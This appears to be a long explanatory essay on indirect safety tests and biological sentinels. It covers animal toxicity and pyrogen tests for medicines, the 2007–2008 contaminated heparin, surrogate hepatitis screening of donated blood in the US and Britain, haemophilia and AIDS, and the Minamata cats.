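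India's National Institute of Biologicals tests medicines before they go on sale. Kumar and colleagues, who work there, report from its records that it tested 4,813 batches on 33,637 animals between April 2013 and March 2023. It had to repeat the test for 30 batches, all blood products, because one guinea pig had died in each first test. All 30 passed the second time.

A toxic batch can pass a repeat test. If a batch would kill one guinea pig in five, two fresh guinea pigs would both survive 64% of the time. But if even half of those 30 batches had been that toxic, the chance of every repeat passing would have been about one in 800, so most of the guinea pigs must have died of something else.

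Investigators have traced some other false alarms to the medicine itself. EFPIA gives the example of a protein drug that contained benzyl alcohol, a common ingredient in injections. Another example is a children's vaccine that contained a lot of sugar. Children swallowed the vaccine, but one country's rules required testers to inject it into a vein. The huge dose that makes the test sensitive to contaminants also makes it sensitive to harmless ingredients. EFPIA also says that identical batches gave significantly different results in different laboratories, and Krämer and Cussler (1996) found that German testers used different numbers of animals, doses and test lengths.

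Dangerous batches are so rare that even a much more consistent test would have had a low predictive value.

### Whether the record justifies dropping the test

A record with no true alarms could mean that none of the batches contained a dangerous contaminant, or that some did and the animals failed to react. By the rule of three, no failures in 4,813 batches means that fewer than about 1 in 1,600 batches of this kind would fail the test. That limit doesn't measure how many contaminated batches would pass. Measuring that would require experiments with deliberately contaminated batches, or evidence of patients harmed by batches that had passed.

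Critics of the test mostly argue that there is almost nothing for it to find. Manufacturers now follow Good Manufacturing Practice, a set of rules that requires them to show in advance that their process gives a consistent product, then to control and document each batch. EFPIA lists a sterility test as the modern safeguard against microbes and a chemical test as the one against endotoxin. For the remaining contaminants, which the mice and guinea pigs were supposed to catch, it lists detailed study of the product, validation of the process, good manufacturing and checks that each batch matches earlier ones. These measures make an unexpected contaminant less likely, but none directly replaces an animal that might react to one.

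This argument is good when applied to a well-run modern factory. It does not show that the test was useless in 1901, when serum makers had few other checks. The German and Indian reviews cannot show how many bad batches the test stopped in the decades before them. The argument is weaker where manufacturing is still poor, which is why a World Health Organization (WHO) committee left the decision about the test to national regulators in 2016. Drug regulators meeting in South Africa that year recommended no longer requiring the test for releasing vaccines, but suggested that countries keep some capacity to perform it.

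Kumar and colleagues, who want to abolish the test, would still let government laboratories use it on the first few batches from a new manufacturer. A Chinese review, *Roles and Drawbacks of Abnormal Toxicity Test in Quality Control*, also recommends phasing out the test while treating new drugs differently from established ones.

Some of the critics have money at stake. EFPIA's members have to pay for the animals, and a false alarm delays a batch they could otherwise sell. Much of the German evidence also came from manufacturers' answers to a questionnaire. The Indian results matter because they came from a government laboratory. Japan's National Institute of Infectious Diseases, another public body, reviewed 20 years of blood products, about 400 batches a year, and found no failures either.

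The best case for keeping the test comes from Russia. In *Current Approaches to the Abnormal Toxicity Test*, Neugodova, Stepanyuk and colleagues (2020) point out that a chemical method such as liquid chromatography finds only the impurities it was set up to find, while an animal may react to one that nobody expected. They also say that some Russian factories do not fully meet international manufacturing standards, and report that the regulator rejected 16 batches of medicine between 2016 and 2019 and that 12 batches of veterinary products failed in 2016 and 2017.

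In their view, European testers got poor results because the European method was too loose. The European rules allow mice to differ in weight by up to 7 grams, about a third of the average mouse's weight, while the Russian rules allow 3 grams. Russian testers also inject the dose in 5 seconds instead of 15 to 30, and watch the mice for 48 hours instead of 24.

Neugodova and colleagues don't say what was wrong with the rejected batches, which makes these failures much weaker evidence. According to Kumar and colleagues, the human medicines that failed in Russia were often cephalosporins, a group of antibiotics, and no biological product had failed since 2012. Injecting a large dose faster may make the drug itself more dangerous to a mouse. Neugodova and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with local anaesthetics, whose safe and toxic doses are so close that the drug's own effects could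 hide those of an impurity. They would exempt such products from the test.

The evidence supports dropping the test for vaccines and blood products from well-inspected factories. The evidence is less clear for antibiotics from factories that regulators do not trust. For those antibiotics, a chemical analysis of the batches that failed would be more useful than another count of the batches that passed.

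### Where the test survives

Europe dropped the test in stages. The European Pharmacopoeia removed it from routine release testing for more than 80 types of product in 1998. In November 2017 its commission voted to delete the test from the remaining 49 standards, 36 of them for human vaccines, and the deletion took effect on 1 January 2019.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) removed its general requirement for the test in August 2015, but manufacturers with existing licences had to apply before they could stop testing. In 2018, the WHO committee that had left the matter to national regulators told countries to disregard the test wherever earlier WHO documents on biological products included it. A second WHO committee agreed in 2019 to remove the test from *The International Pharmacopoeia*.

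Other countries followed at different speeds. Feavers, Lei and colleagues report in *Conference report WHO informal consultation on the draft WHO Guideline* (2025) that Japan had removed the test for all vaccines by March 2023 and that Indonesia no longer requires it. They add that countries have been slow to follow WHO's advice, which is not legally binding. Later that year an expert committee recommended WHO's *Guidelines on the replacement or removal of animal tests* (2025), which cover animal tests for biological products more broadly.

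In late 2024, when Kumar and colleagues wrote, Russia still required the test, and India required it for some blood products, enzymes and hormones. China has since relaxed its rules. Under the pharmacopoeia that took effect there in October 2025, companies decide whether to keep the test based on a risk assessment, according to *Chinese Pharmacopoeia 2025 Edition Implementation Announced* (2025), a guide for foreign manufacturers by the consultancy Cisema. A company that sells the same vaccine worldwide may therefore have to keep injecting animals for one market after its own regulator has stopped requiring the test.

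### Rabbits and horseshoe crabs

Drug makers used another broad animal test for a more specific purpose, to prevent fevers after injections. In the early twentieth century, patients often developed these fevers even when the injected solution was sterile. In the 1920s the American biochemist Florence Seibert traced them to bacteria that had grown in the distilled water. Heating killed the bacteria but left behind substances that caused fever, mainly endotoxin, a component of the outer wall of many bacteria.

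This work led to the rabbit pyrogen test (a pyrogen is anything that causes fever). In the American version, the tester injects the product into an ear vein of three rabbits and tracks their temperatures for three hours. The product passes if no rabbit's temperature rises by 0.5°C or more. Otherwise the tester injects five more rabbits, and the product passes if no more than three of the eight had such a rise and the eight rises total no more than 3.3°C.

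A rabbit can develop a fever from endotoxin, parts of other microbes or a chemical that nobody has identified. The test can therefore detect many kinds of contaminants, but only those that cause a fever within hours. The result is easier to interpret than the death of a guinea pig because fever is the effect the tester wants to prevent in patients, and rabbits and people respond to endotoxin at roughly similar doses.

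The alternative came from the horseshoe crab, whose blood clots on contact with endotoxin. Frederik Bang and Jack Levin discovered this at an American marine laboratory, and found that an extract of the crab's blood cells, called Limulus amoebocyte lysate (LAL), also clots in a test tube. Endotoxin sets off a series of enzymes in the extract, each activating the next, until the liquid turns to gel. The reaction can detect a few trillionths of a gram of endotoxin per millilitre.

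It also gives a quantity that a regulator can set a limit on. For most injected drugs,

endotoxin limit = *K* / *M*,

where *K* is 5 endotoxin units per kilogram of body weight per hour, roughly the threshold for fever, and *M* is the largest dose of the drug that a patient may receive per kilogram in an hour. A drug given at up to 10 milligrams per kilogram may therefore contain no more than 0.5 units per milligram.

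Manufacturers gained a faster, more sensitive and more consistent test and no longer needed a colony of rabbits, but they lost the ability to notice other causes of fever. If a product contains a pyrogen from a fungus or from a type of bacterium that makes no endotoxin, the LAL test can give an accurate result while patients still fall ill.

The monocyte activation test, a newer method, recovers some of this breadth. It exposes human white blood cells to the product and measures the fever-inducing signalling proteins they release. These cells respond to many pyrogens besides endotoxin, and they have the advantage of being human. The test still misses anything that raises body temperature by another route, such as a chemical that acts directly on the brain.

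Europe now relies on the endotoxin and monocyte tests. According to Milne (2025), in *Safety tests for vaccines*, the European Pharmacopoeia stopped requiring the rabbit test for any product on 1 July 2025, and the date for removing the test itself was 1 January 2026. Manufacturers should choose between the two remaining tests according to the risk that their product contains pyrogens other than endotoxin, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Endotoxin testing milestone reached with European Pharmacopoeia's animal shift*. A manufacturer that uses only the endotoxin test has to judge this risk correctly beforehand, because the test does not detect other pyrogens.

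### The heparin of 2007 and 2008

Patients on kidney dialysis regularly receive heparin, a drug made from pig intestines, to keep their blood from clotting in the machine. In January 2008, health officials in Missouri told the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that children on dialysis at one hospital were having sudden allergic-type reactions.

The agency asked other clinics for similar cases. *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (Blossom and colleagues, 2008) reports 152 reactions in 113 patients in 13 states, starting in November 2007. The patients often had low blood pressure, nausea and shortness of breath within 30 minutes of receiving heparin. The investigators compared 21 dialysis centres that had seen reactions with 23 that had not. All 21 used heparin from Baxter, but only one of the 23 did.

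The dialysis patients had become sentinels for everyone else who received heparin. They got large doses repeatedly, while staff monitored them and could compare one session with the next. It also helped that the reactions came soon after the dose. If the contaminant had instead damaged their kidneys or caused cancer years later, nobody would have had much reason to suspect a particular batch of heparin.

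The standard tests could not distinguish the bad batches from the good ones. *Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate is a contaminant in heparin associated with adverse clinical events* (Guerrini et al., 2008) identified the contaminant using nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals how the atoms in a molecule are arranged, and other detailed methods. It was a long chain of sugars similar to heparin but with a different repeating unit and an unusual number of sulphate groups. Chemists can make it from chondroitin sulphate, a cheap material from animal cartilage. In March 2008 the FDA said the contaminant made up 5 to 20% of the samples examined so far. Many investigators suspected that someone in the Chinese supply chain had added it to save money.

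The American activity test for heparin missed oversulphated chondroitin sulphate because this contaminant also slows clotting. The test measured how well a sample kept sheep plasma from clotting, compared with standard heparin. The contaminant has a weaker effect than heparin, but a mixture of the two could still reach the required strength. The test was designed to catch weak heparin and could not show that another substance was contributing to the effect, so anyone who wanted to pass off a cheap substitute had a good reason to choose one that would pass.

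*Contaminated Heparin Associated with Adverse Clinical Events and Activation of the Contact System* (Kishimoto et al., 2008) explains how the contaminant caused harm. It activates enzymes in the blood that produce bradykinin, which widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. When pigs were infused with the contaminant, their blood pressure fell. An animal test might therefore have caught the contaminated batches, but only if it used a suitable species and measured blood pressure. Five mice watched only for deaths might well have survived. Until January 2026, the European Pharmacopoeia included a general animal test for substances that lower blood pressure, but it is not clear that the animals would have reacted to this contaminant.

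The case is also relevant to the argument that good manufacturing makes broad tests unnecessary. The FDA had approved the Chinese plant that supplied Baxter's raw heparin, but had not inspected it because officials confused it with a plant with a similar name. By April 2008 the agency had received reports of 81 deaths in heparin patients with allergic symptoms or low blood pressure, although it could not establish that heparin had caused them all.

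American regulators soon required manufacturers to check heparin by nuclear magnetic resonance. In 2009 the US Pharmacopeia also replaced the sheep plasma test with one that measures how well heparin and the blood protein antithrombin together block a clotting enzyme. Oversulphated chondroitin sulphate barely works through antithrombin, so it now adds almost nothing to a batch's measured strength.

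## Screening donated blood before the hepatitis C virus was known

In the 1970s, blood services knew that some of the blood they supplied was giving people hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, but they could not tell which donations were responsible. The only tests available measured something other than the infection itself, and experts argued for more than a decade about whether to discard blood based on the results.

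### A disease defined by elimination

Doctors had known since at least the end of the Second World War that transfusions could transmit hepatitis. In the 1970s blood services began testing donations for the hepatitis B virus, and researchers developed a test for hepatitis A. Patients still developed hepatitis after transfusions. Most of them had neither virus, so doctors called the illness non-A, non-B hepatitis.

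Non-A, non-B hepatitis was named for the viruses doctors had ruled out. *The Report* (2024) of the Infected Blood Inquiry, a British public inquiry into how patients caught viruses from their treatment, describes how doctors diagnosed it. If a patient's liver tests stayed abnormal, neither known virus was present and there was no more obvious cause, they concluded that the patient probably had an undiscovered virus. They could not be sure that there was only one such virus.

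In May 1988 Chiron, an American biotechnology company, announced that it had cloned the virus, which researchers named hepatitis C. The scientific papers followed in 1989. British blood services did not start testing every donation for the virus until September 1991.

### Two indirect tests

Blood services already had one crude proxy, whether the donor was paid. According to a Lancet editorial, *Screening of Blood Donors for Non-A Non-B Hepatitis* (1981), paid donors were much more likely to transmit hepatitis, probably because they were poorer, and recognising this had done more to prevent the disease than the hepatitis B test. British donors were volunteers, so Britain had nothing more to gain from this proxy.

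One candidate for a better proxy was alanine aminotransferase, or ALT, an enzyme found in liver cells. Specialists told the Infected Blood Inquiry (2020) that damaged cells release it into the blood, where a laboratory can measure it. A donor who carried the unknown virus might feel well and still have a slightly damaged liver, so a high reading could identify a carrier. But drinking and obesity also raise ALT. ALT levels also rise and fall in non-A, non-B hepatitis, so a carrier might have a normal reading when they donated.

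The other candidate was anti-HBc, an antibody to the core antigen of hepatitis B, a protein inside that virus. People who have had hepatitis B usually keep this antibody long after they recover. The disease being screened for was by definition not hepatitis B, but the reasoning was that people catch hepatitis B through blood, needles and sex, and that a donor exposed to one blood-borne virus was more likely to have been exposed to another.

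A high ALT level might be caused by the hepatitis C virus itself. Anti-HBc, an antibody to hepatitis B, was linked to the hepatitis C virus only through the donor's past, so it would be useless in any population where different people caught the two infections.

### How much hepatitis the tests might prevent

Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were well placed to examine the ALT test because they were following patients after open-heart surgery and had samples from the donors. Alter, Purcell and colleagues (1981) reported on 283 patients and 3,359 donors in *Donor Transaminase and Recipient Hepatitis*. They took blood from each patient every week or two for three months, then less often for up to nine months. They did not withhold donations with high ALT because nobody yet knew what a high reading meant.

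Hepatitis developed in 36 patients, and 35 of the cases were non-A, non-B. It developed in 15 (29%) of the 52 patients who received at least one donation with an ALT above 53 units per litre, compared with 21 (9%) of the 231 who received no such donation.

It would be easy to conclude that discarding the high-ALT donations would have prevented all 15 cases, or 42% of the total. But each patient received about 12 donations, and any of the others could have carried the virus. Alter and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that the 52 patients would have had the same 9% risk as everyone else if they had received only blood with normal ALT:

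share prevented = (*A* − *I* × *N*) / *T*,

where *A* is the number of cases among patients who received high-ALT blood, *N* is the number of such patients, *I* is the risk among the other patients, and *T* is the total number of cases. This gives (15 − 0.091 × 52) / 36, or about 29%.

The balance between hepatitis prevented and blood lost depends on the limit:

| Discard donations with ALT above | Hepatitis prevented | Donations lost |
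|---|---|---|
| 33 units per litre | 32% | 5.3% |
| 45 | 28% | 2.8% |
| 53 | 29% | 1.6% |
| 63 | 12% | 1.0% |
| 88 | 9% | 0.4% |

A limit of 53 gave nearly all the benefit of the strictest limit with less than a third of the loss. The team chose it after seeing which limit worked best in these patients, which tends to make a test look better than it is. They checked the expected loss on 791 other donors and got 1.4%, but they had no second group of patients to check the benefit on.

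Patients who receive more blood are more likely to get both a high-ALT donation and an infected one, which could also explain the result. The team therefore counted cases per 1,000 donations as well. There were 20.7 among patients who received high-ALT blood and 7.8 among the rest, so the amount of blood could not explain much of the difference.

The Transfusion-Transmitted Viruses study, a larger American project that followed 1,513 patients, had published similar results a few months earlier. Its best evidence came from 225 patients who had each received only one donation, so there was no doubt whose blood was responsible. Among them, hepatitis was ten times as common after a donation with an ALT above 45 as after one with a lower ALT. The study estimated that screening could prevent about 40% of cases, but without the correction for other donors. Alter and colleagues recalculated the figure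 from the single-donation patients and got 28.5%.

The NIH's heart-surgery patients also provided evidence on anti-HBc. Koziol, Holland and colleagues, in *Antibody to Hepatitis B Core Antigen as a Paradoxical Marker* (1986), tested stored samples from 6,293 donors to 481 patients. Of the 193 patients who received at least one donation with the antibody, 23 (11.9%) developed non-A, non-B hepatitis, compared with 12 of the other 288 (4.2%). Screening would have excluded 4% of donors and, with the same correction, prevented 43% of cases.

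Koziol and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 66%, a specificity of 62% and a predictive value of 11.9% for the test. These figures are for patients who had received about 13 donations each, and a patient who stayed well counts as a false positive if even one of those donations had the antibody. A blood bank, however, has to decide about each donation separately. The 193 patients had received about 255 positive donations, which accounted for about 15 cases, so a bank would have had to discard about 17 donations to prevent one case. The 1981 figures for ALT imply discarding five or six donations for each case prevented.

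The anti-HBc test seemed to work, but nobody could fully explain why. If it worked by identifying donors with a risky past, the antibody to hepatitis B's surface protein should have worked too, because it is also a sign of past infection, but it did not. Patients who received two anti-HBc-positive donations were hardly more likely to develop hepatitis than those who received one (14.3% against 12.1%), and none of the ten who received three did, although these groups were small. Koziol and colleagues mentioned a suggestion that the viruses behind the two kinds of hepatitis had a common origin, but hepatitis C turned out to belong to a quite different family from hepatitis B.

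Donors with one marker rarely had the other. Of the 2,549 donors given both tests, 103 had anti-HBc and 36 had high ALT, but only three had both markers. Each test may have detected carriers that the other missed. Among the 230 patients whose donors had both tests, 4.5% of those who received blood with neither marker developed hepatitis, compared with 19% of the rest. The same formula suggests that using both tests could have prevented 57% of cases among these patients.

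These were all predictions. Nobody had yet discarded blood with the markers and counted whether fewer patients developed hepatitis.

### A mild illness with late consequences

Whether preventing a third of the cases was worth the lost blood depended on how serious the disease was. At first it seemed mild. Only about a quarter of patients became jaundiced, and other symptoms were usually minor. Researchers found most of the cases in the American studies only because they tested the patients' blood on a schedule.

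The heart-surgery studies had followed most patients for less than a year, which was too short to see the worst harm. Hepatitis C typically takes two or three decades to cause cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that can lead to liver failure or cancer. Koziol and colleagues noted that nearly every study that looked for chronic hepatitis had found high rates of it, and that 10 to 20% of the patients who had biopsies had cirrhosis.

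A mild early illness did not mean that a patient would recover. *Detection of Antibody to Hepatitis C Virus in Prospectively Followed Transfusion Recipients* (Alter, Purcell and colleagues, 1989) compared 15 patients whose hepatitis became chronic with five who recovered within a year. Three of the five who recovered had been jaundiced, compared with four of the 15 with chronic disease. Of the 14 chronic patients who had biopsies, four had cirrhosis. The researchers had chosen the 15 because their diagnoses were the most certain, so the proportion with cirrhosis among all infected patients would be lower. Still, in this small group, patients without jaundice, who had less reason to see a doctor early on, were more likely to have liver disease years later.

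This made the disease easy to undercount. In 1984 Brian Dow and Eddie Follett reported that it was "not a major problem" in the west of Scotland, where the transfusion service had heard of only 14 cases in four years. Doctors were required to report only "infective jaundice", which most patients did not have. Three years later Dow wrote that transfusion centres never heard about 99% of cases.

Another British study, of 248 heart-surgery patients, concluded in 1983 that the disease probably led to significant chronic liver disease "very rarely indeed". Doctors had recognised the disease only in the mid-1970s, so nobody could yet have followed patients for long enough to know.

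### The United States adopts the tests

In 1981 Alter and colleagues described ALT screening as a "tenuous balance" of risk and benefit. They estimated that it might prevent 90,000 cases of hepatitis a year in the United States, but would cost about $20 million and lose 45,000 donors and more than 90,000 units of blood. They did not say whether blood banks should start screening at once or wait for a randomised trial. In 1984 Alter and his colleague Paul Holland were still recommending a trial.

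By 1986 they had changed their minds. The Koziol paper, which both co-wrote, argued that the benefits of surrogate testing now appeared to outweigh its disadvantages. They now thought nobody would ever run the trial. Blood banks were turning away donors at risk of AIDS, which would probably reduce hepatitis as well, and the rarer hepatitis became, the more patients a trial would need. No test for the virus seemed close either.

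They also knew more about the disease's effects. About 3 million Americans received transfusions each year. If 5% developed hepatitis, half of those cases became chronic, and a tenth of the chronic cases led to cirrhosis, then transfusions were causing 150,000 cases of hepatitis and 7,500 of cirrhosis a year. Preventing a third of these infections would spare 50,000 people hepatitis and 2,500 cirrhosis. The tests were still inaccurate, but infection now looked much more serious than in 1981.

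An FDA advisory committee recommended both tests in February 1986. American blood banks introduced them in 1986 and 1987, according to NIH's *Infectious Disease Testing for Blood Transfusions* (1995). Some European countries had started testing much earlier, including West Germany, which had tested donors' ALT since 1965.

### Britain waits

Britain never made either test routine. An advisory group considered ALT testing in 1978 and 1979 and raised objections that recurred throughout the 1980s. Many things other than hepatitis raise ALT, and the test would exclude about 3% of new donors. The blood service would also have to decide what to tell apparently healthy people whose readings were high.

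Evidence supported some of these concerns. In Edinburgh, Jack Gillon and colleagues found raised ALT in 2.4% of donors and attributed 82% of the raised readings to causes other than a virus, mainly obesity and alcohol. *Surrogate Testing for Non A Non B Hepatitis* (1987), a letter to The Lancet from Marcela Contreras and colleagues at the North London Blood Transfusion Centre, put the cost of the two tests at their centre at £254,000 a year or more. They asked whether the disease was as common in Britain as in the United States, and whether it had the same consequences. These questions were reasonable, since hepatitis B was less common in Britain.

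For years nobody did the research to answer these questions. In June 1981 Brian McClelland, who ran the Edinburgh centre, proposed following 600 patients for two years. Colleagues on a national working party replied that researchers had already followed 768 patients in the early 1970s and kept samples. But that study had excluded every patient whose liver damage might have had another cause, so it was bound to find few cases. Many of its samples then turned out to have been lost in power failures, and the duplicates had been thrown away when a unit closed.

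McClelland tried again in January 1983, proposing an 18-month study that would have cost £63,000, about a quarter of the North London centre's later estimate for one year of screening. Nobody funded it. Attention turned to AIDS, and the working party on transfusion hepatitis did not meet between September 1983 and November 1986.

Before that November meeting, its chairman, Harold Gunson, estimated that if 3% of Britain's 750,000 transfusion patients developed the disease each year, there would be 22,500 cases. The tests might prevent 6,750 to 9,000 of them, along with 675 to 900 cases of cirrhosis. Gunson applied the 10% rate of cirrhosis to all cases, while Koziol and colleagues applied it only to the half of cases that became chronic, which would lower his estimate to about 340 to 450 cases of cirrhosis prevented a year. Gunson also doubted that the disease was so common, and noted that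 about half of transfusion patients died of their original illness within a year.

The working party decided to count how many donors had the markers, without following the patients who received their blood. Contreras pointed out that this was only a first step. John Forrester, a Scottish health official, wrote in a note after the meeting that the working party had chosen research "of no great significance or scientific interest" because the prospect of research would help to resist pressure for screening.

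The study was funded in April 1988, 12 days before Chiron's announcement. Its final report, two years later, found raised ALT in 3.1% of 9,741 samples but was inconclusive about whether screening would prevent hepatitis.

In July 1987 McClelland and the other Scottish transfusion directors wrote in The Lancet that testing was "irrational, perhaps, but inescapable". They argued that a proper study would take three or four years and that its results would probably come three or four years too late. Contreras and her colleague John Barbara replied that transfusion services must not give in to irrational pressure for unproven measures.

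The Infected Blood Inquiry agreed with the Scottish directors. It concluded that Britain could and should have introduced surrogate testing in the first half of the 1980s, and had no proper justification for not doing so by January 1987 at the latest. According to the Inquiry, officials would not approve screening without further research, and would not approve the research because of its cost. It also noted that the blood services had introduced hepatitis B testing in 1972 knowing that it would detect fewer than half of infected donations.

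A High Court judge, Mr Justice Burton, had reached a similar conclusion in 2001 in a case that infected patients brought against the National Blood Authority. The main practical objection to the tests was the loss of blood, and he found little evidence that other countries had run short after introducing them. The Inquiry added that Britain would have lost at most about 5% of its donors, roughly a third of the usual yearly turnover.

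The Inquiry judged officials on what they could have known at the time, but it applied today's principles, which put patient safety ahead of cost. Someone who gave more weight to cost could defend the decision not to screen in 1981, when nobody knew whether the American results applied to Britain, but would find it much harder to defend going most of a decade without finding out whether they did.

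### Checking the predictions

Once there was a test for the virus, Alter and colleagues, for their 1989 paper, tested the stored samples and found 15 donors with hepatitis C antibodies whose blood had gone to patients who became infected. Eight of the 15 also had anti-HBc, so the surrogate tests would have excluded at least 53% of them.

ALT testing did not raise this figure, because the four donors with high ALT, out of 12 with a result, all had anti-HBc as well. The other three donors had no ALT result and no anti-HBc. If all three had high ALT, the two tests together would have caught 11 of the 15 donors.

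The result is close to the earlier predictions but does not independently confirm them, because the patients came from the same series of heart operations. Better evidence came from Canada, where researchers ran the kind of randomised trial that the Americans had given up on. They enrolled 4,588 patients and compared those given blood screened with both surrogate tests to those given blood without this screening.

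Blajchman (1995) reported in *Post-transfusion hepatitis impact of non-A, non-B hepatitis surrogate tests* that screening reduced hepatitis of all kinds by 40% (*p* = 0.065) and hepatitis C by 70% (*p* = 0.05). The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tests had no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05, so neither result is strong by itself. Together with the earlier studies, these results make it likely that the tests prevented a substantial share of hepatitis C, though the 70% figure is very uncertain.

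The British sceptics may have been right that the disease was less common in Britain. In *Low incidence of non-A, non-B post-transfusion hepatitis in London* (1991), Barbara, Aloysius and colleagues followed 387 surgical patients who had received blood from an average of three donors each. At the rate per donation in Alter's 1981 study, about 12 patients would have developed hepatitis, but the incidence in London was low. The study does not show the British rate in 1981, because British services had since asked people at risk of AIDS not to give blood.

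### What the tests were worth afterwards

The surrogate tests lost most of their value once blood banks could test for hepatitis C antibodies. *Declining value of alanine aminotransferase in screening of blood donors* (1995) used records of 2.3 million American donations from 1991 to 1993. Before the antibody test, ALT screening detected about 1,800 infectious donations per million. Afterwards, it detected about three per million that the antibody test missed. Only 8 in 10,000 donations with high ALT and no hepatitis C antibodies carried the virus. Continuing ALT screening would cost about $7.9 million for each year of healthy life it saved.

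ALT was still as good a sign of liver damage as before, but the antibody test had already removed nearly all the infected donors. A high reading now usually meant that the donor drank, was overweight or was a man, since healthy men have higher ALT than healthy women. An NIH panel that reviewed the tests in January 1995 estimated that the country was losing about 200,000 donations a year to ALT testing, and recommended stopping it.

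One argument for still using the ALT test was that infected donors could pass on the virus before they produced antibodies. In Alter's 1989 patients, antibodies took an average of 22 weeks after the transfusion to appear. Newer antibody tests detected infections sooner, but ALT still rose about four weeks before they could. The panel found no clinical evidence that using ALT to detect these early infections made transfusions safer.

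The panel kept the anti-HBc test for other reasons. It helped to catch some hepatitis B infections that the standard test missed. It may also have been excluding up to a third of donations from people who had caught HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, too recently to have antibodies to it. People catch HIV in many of the same ways as hepatitis B, so a test that picked out donors who had taken risks helped to screen for both viruses. The panel expected this benefit to shrink as more people were vaccinated against hepatitis B, since a vaccinated donor can take the same risks without developing anti-HBc.

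### Haemophilia and AIDS in 1982

People with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly, were among those most exposed to infected blood. In the 1970s many began using concentrates of the clotting factor they lacked, which manufacturers made from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. One infected donor could contaminate a whole batch, so these patients were likely to be exposed to a new blood-borne virus before most other people. They gave an early warning about non-A, non-B hepatitis. In 1978 Eric Preston and colleagues published liver biopsies from people with haemophilia that helped convince British doctors of the disease's long-term danger.

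In July 1982 the US Centers for Disease Control reported that three men with haemophilia had developed *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that is very rare in people with healthy immune systems. Over the previous year doctors had seen it in gay men and in people who injected drugs, as part of the condition soon known as AIDS. The three men belonged to neither group, but all had used clotting factor concentrate. Manufacturers filtered the concentrate to remove bacteria, so the most likely explanation was a virus small enough to pass through the filters.

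The first three AIDS cases in men with haemophilia were an early sign that blood could carry the disease, before anyone had identified HIV. The warning was more useful to other patients than to people with haemophilia. AIDS usually appears years after infection, so by the time the three men fell ill, many others who used the same products already had the virus. Britain had 4,000 to 6,000 people with bleeding disorders at any one time, and the Infected Blood Inquiry found that about 1,250 of them caught HIV, including an estimated 380 children. Almost all of those infected with HIV also had hepatitis C. Across all patients, the Inquiry attributes more than 3,000 deaths to infected blood, blood products and tissue.

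British experts also discussed anti-HBc as a surrogate test for AIDS in 1983, and in April 1984 they applied for money to study it. By that summer they expected a direct test soon, and universal screening for HIV began in October 1985. The Inquiry noted that if Britain had adopted anti-HBc testing against AIDS, it would also have caught some donors with hepatitis C.

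## The cats of Minamata Bay

Minamata disease is damage to the nervous system caused by methylmercury, a mercury compound that builds up in fish. It is named after Minamata, a fishing and factory town in southern Japan where the chemical company Chisso released the compound into the bay. Cats in the town convulsed and died for about three years before a doctor reported the disease in people. Researchers later fed cats the fish and then the factory's waste, so cats served first as accidental sentinels and then as bioassay subjects.

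Much of the history below comes from the European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, by Takashi Yorifuji, Toshihide Tsuda and Masazumi Harada. Harada had studied the disease since 1961, and all three are harsh critics of the company and the government.

### What people noticed before 1956

Chisso began making acetaldehyde, a raw material for plastics and other chemicals, in 1932. The process used mercury as a catalyst, and some of that mercury turned into methylmercury and left the factory in the wastewater. A change to the process in 1951 probably increased the methylmercury waste, and one estimate is that it had grown more than eightfold by 1959.

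Fishermen saw that something was wrong with the water long before anyone fell visibly ill. Barnacles would not grow on boats moored near the factory's outfall. From about 1950, fish swam wildly at the surface, seabirds could no longer fly, and shellfish washed up rotting. The fishing cooperative's recorded catch fell from an average of 459 tonnes a year in 1950–1953 to 172 tonnes in 1955 and 96 tonnes in 1956. The company dismissed such complaints as unscientific.

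In 1952 the fishermen asked Kumamoto Prefecture, the regional government, for help. An inspector, Reiji Miyoshi, visited the factory and recommended analysing its discharge, and the company handed over documents that mentioned its use of mercury. The prefecture did nothing further, and the scientists who later spent years searching for the poison never used those documents.

The cats began to behave strangely around 1953. They drooled, staggered, ran in circles, leapt into the air and had convulsions, and some fell into the sea and drowned. By August 1954 the village of Modo had lost its cats, and a local newspaper reported that the fishermen there were annoyed by the resulting increase in mice. That article is the best evidence of how people saw the deaths at the time, because most other descriptions were written by people who already knew what happened later.

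Ui (1992), in *Minamata Disease*, writes that the fishing community spoke of "dancing cats" and wondered whether they were a bad omen. Jun Ui was an engineer who helped expose the company, so he had spoken to people who were there, but he was writing decades later. Even if he is right, fearing an omen is very different from concluding that the fish are poisonous.

*Atlantic Bottlenose Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) as A Sentinel for Exposure to Mercury* compares the cats to the canary in the coal mine and says that the residents, unlike the miners, missed the meaning of the warning for at least six years. This is a little unfair to the residents, because a rescue party with a canary knew which gas it feared and had decided beforehand to retreat if the bird fell. Nobody in Minamata had chosen the cats as a warning or planned what to do if they died.

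The cats fell ill early because they lived on the same fish as their owners, including table scraps, and ate a lot of it for their size. A 4-kilogram cat that eats 200 grams of fish a day takes in 50 grams per kilogram of body weight. A 60-kilogram person would have to eat 3 kilograms a day to match that. This difference could explain much of why the cats fell ill before people did, even if they were no more sensitive to methylmercury.

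The head start was also smaller than it looks. Later research traced the first human patient back to 1942, and *Adverse Effects of Methylmercury* dates the earliest of the cases that doctors found in 1956 to about 1953, when the cats began to die. The cats gave warning before anyone recognised the human disease, but after the first people had it. Doctors had seen a few patients with unexplained neurological symptoms without realising that they shared a new disease, while anyone could see that a village had no cats left.

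### The fish come under suspicion

On 21 April 1956 Kaneki Noda, a paediatrician at Chisso's hospital, examined a five-year-old girl who slurred her words and could not walk steadily. Two days later her younger sister developed the same symptoms. Noda learned of more cases nearby and notified the public health centre on 1 May, now considered the date of the disease's official discovery. By the end of August the hospital's director, Hajime Hosokawa, had identified 30 cases, including 11 deaths.

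The first patients were neighbours, so officials suspected an infection. They moved the patients to an isolation ward and sprayed their houses with disinfectant.

A team from Kumamoto University soon found a better explanation. According to *Minamata Disease and KU Researchers* (2022), the team began repeatedly visiting 40 households with patients and 68 without in September 1956. Yorifuji (2020), in *Lessons From an Early-stage Epidemiological Study of Minamata Disease*, reports that the odds of eating fish from the bay almost every day were 26.7 times as high in households with patients as in those without (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 88.2). The interval is wide because the survey was small, but even its lower end indicates a very strong association. In November the university reported that the disease was food poisoning from bay fish, probably caused by a heavy metal, and that it suspected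 the factory's waste was the source.

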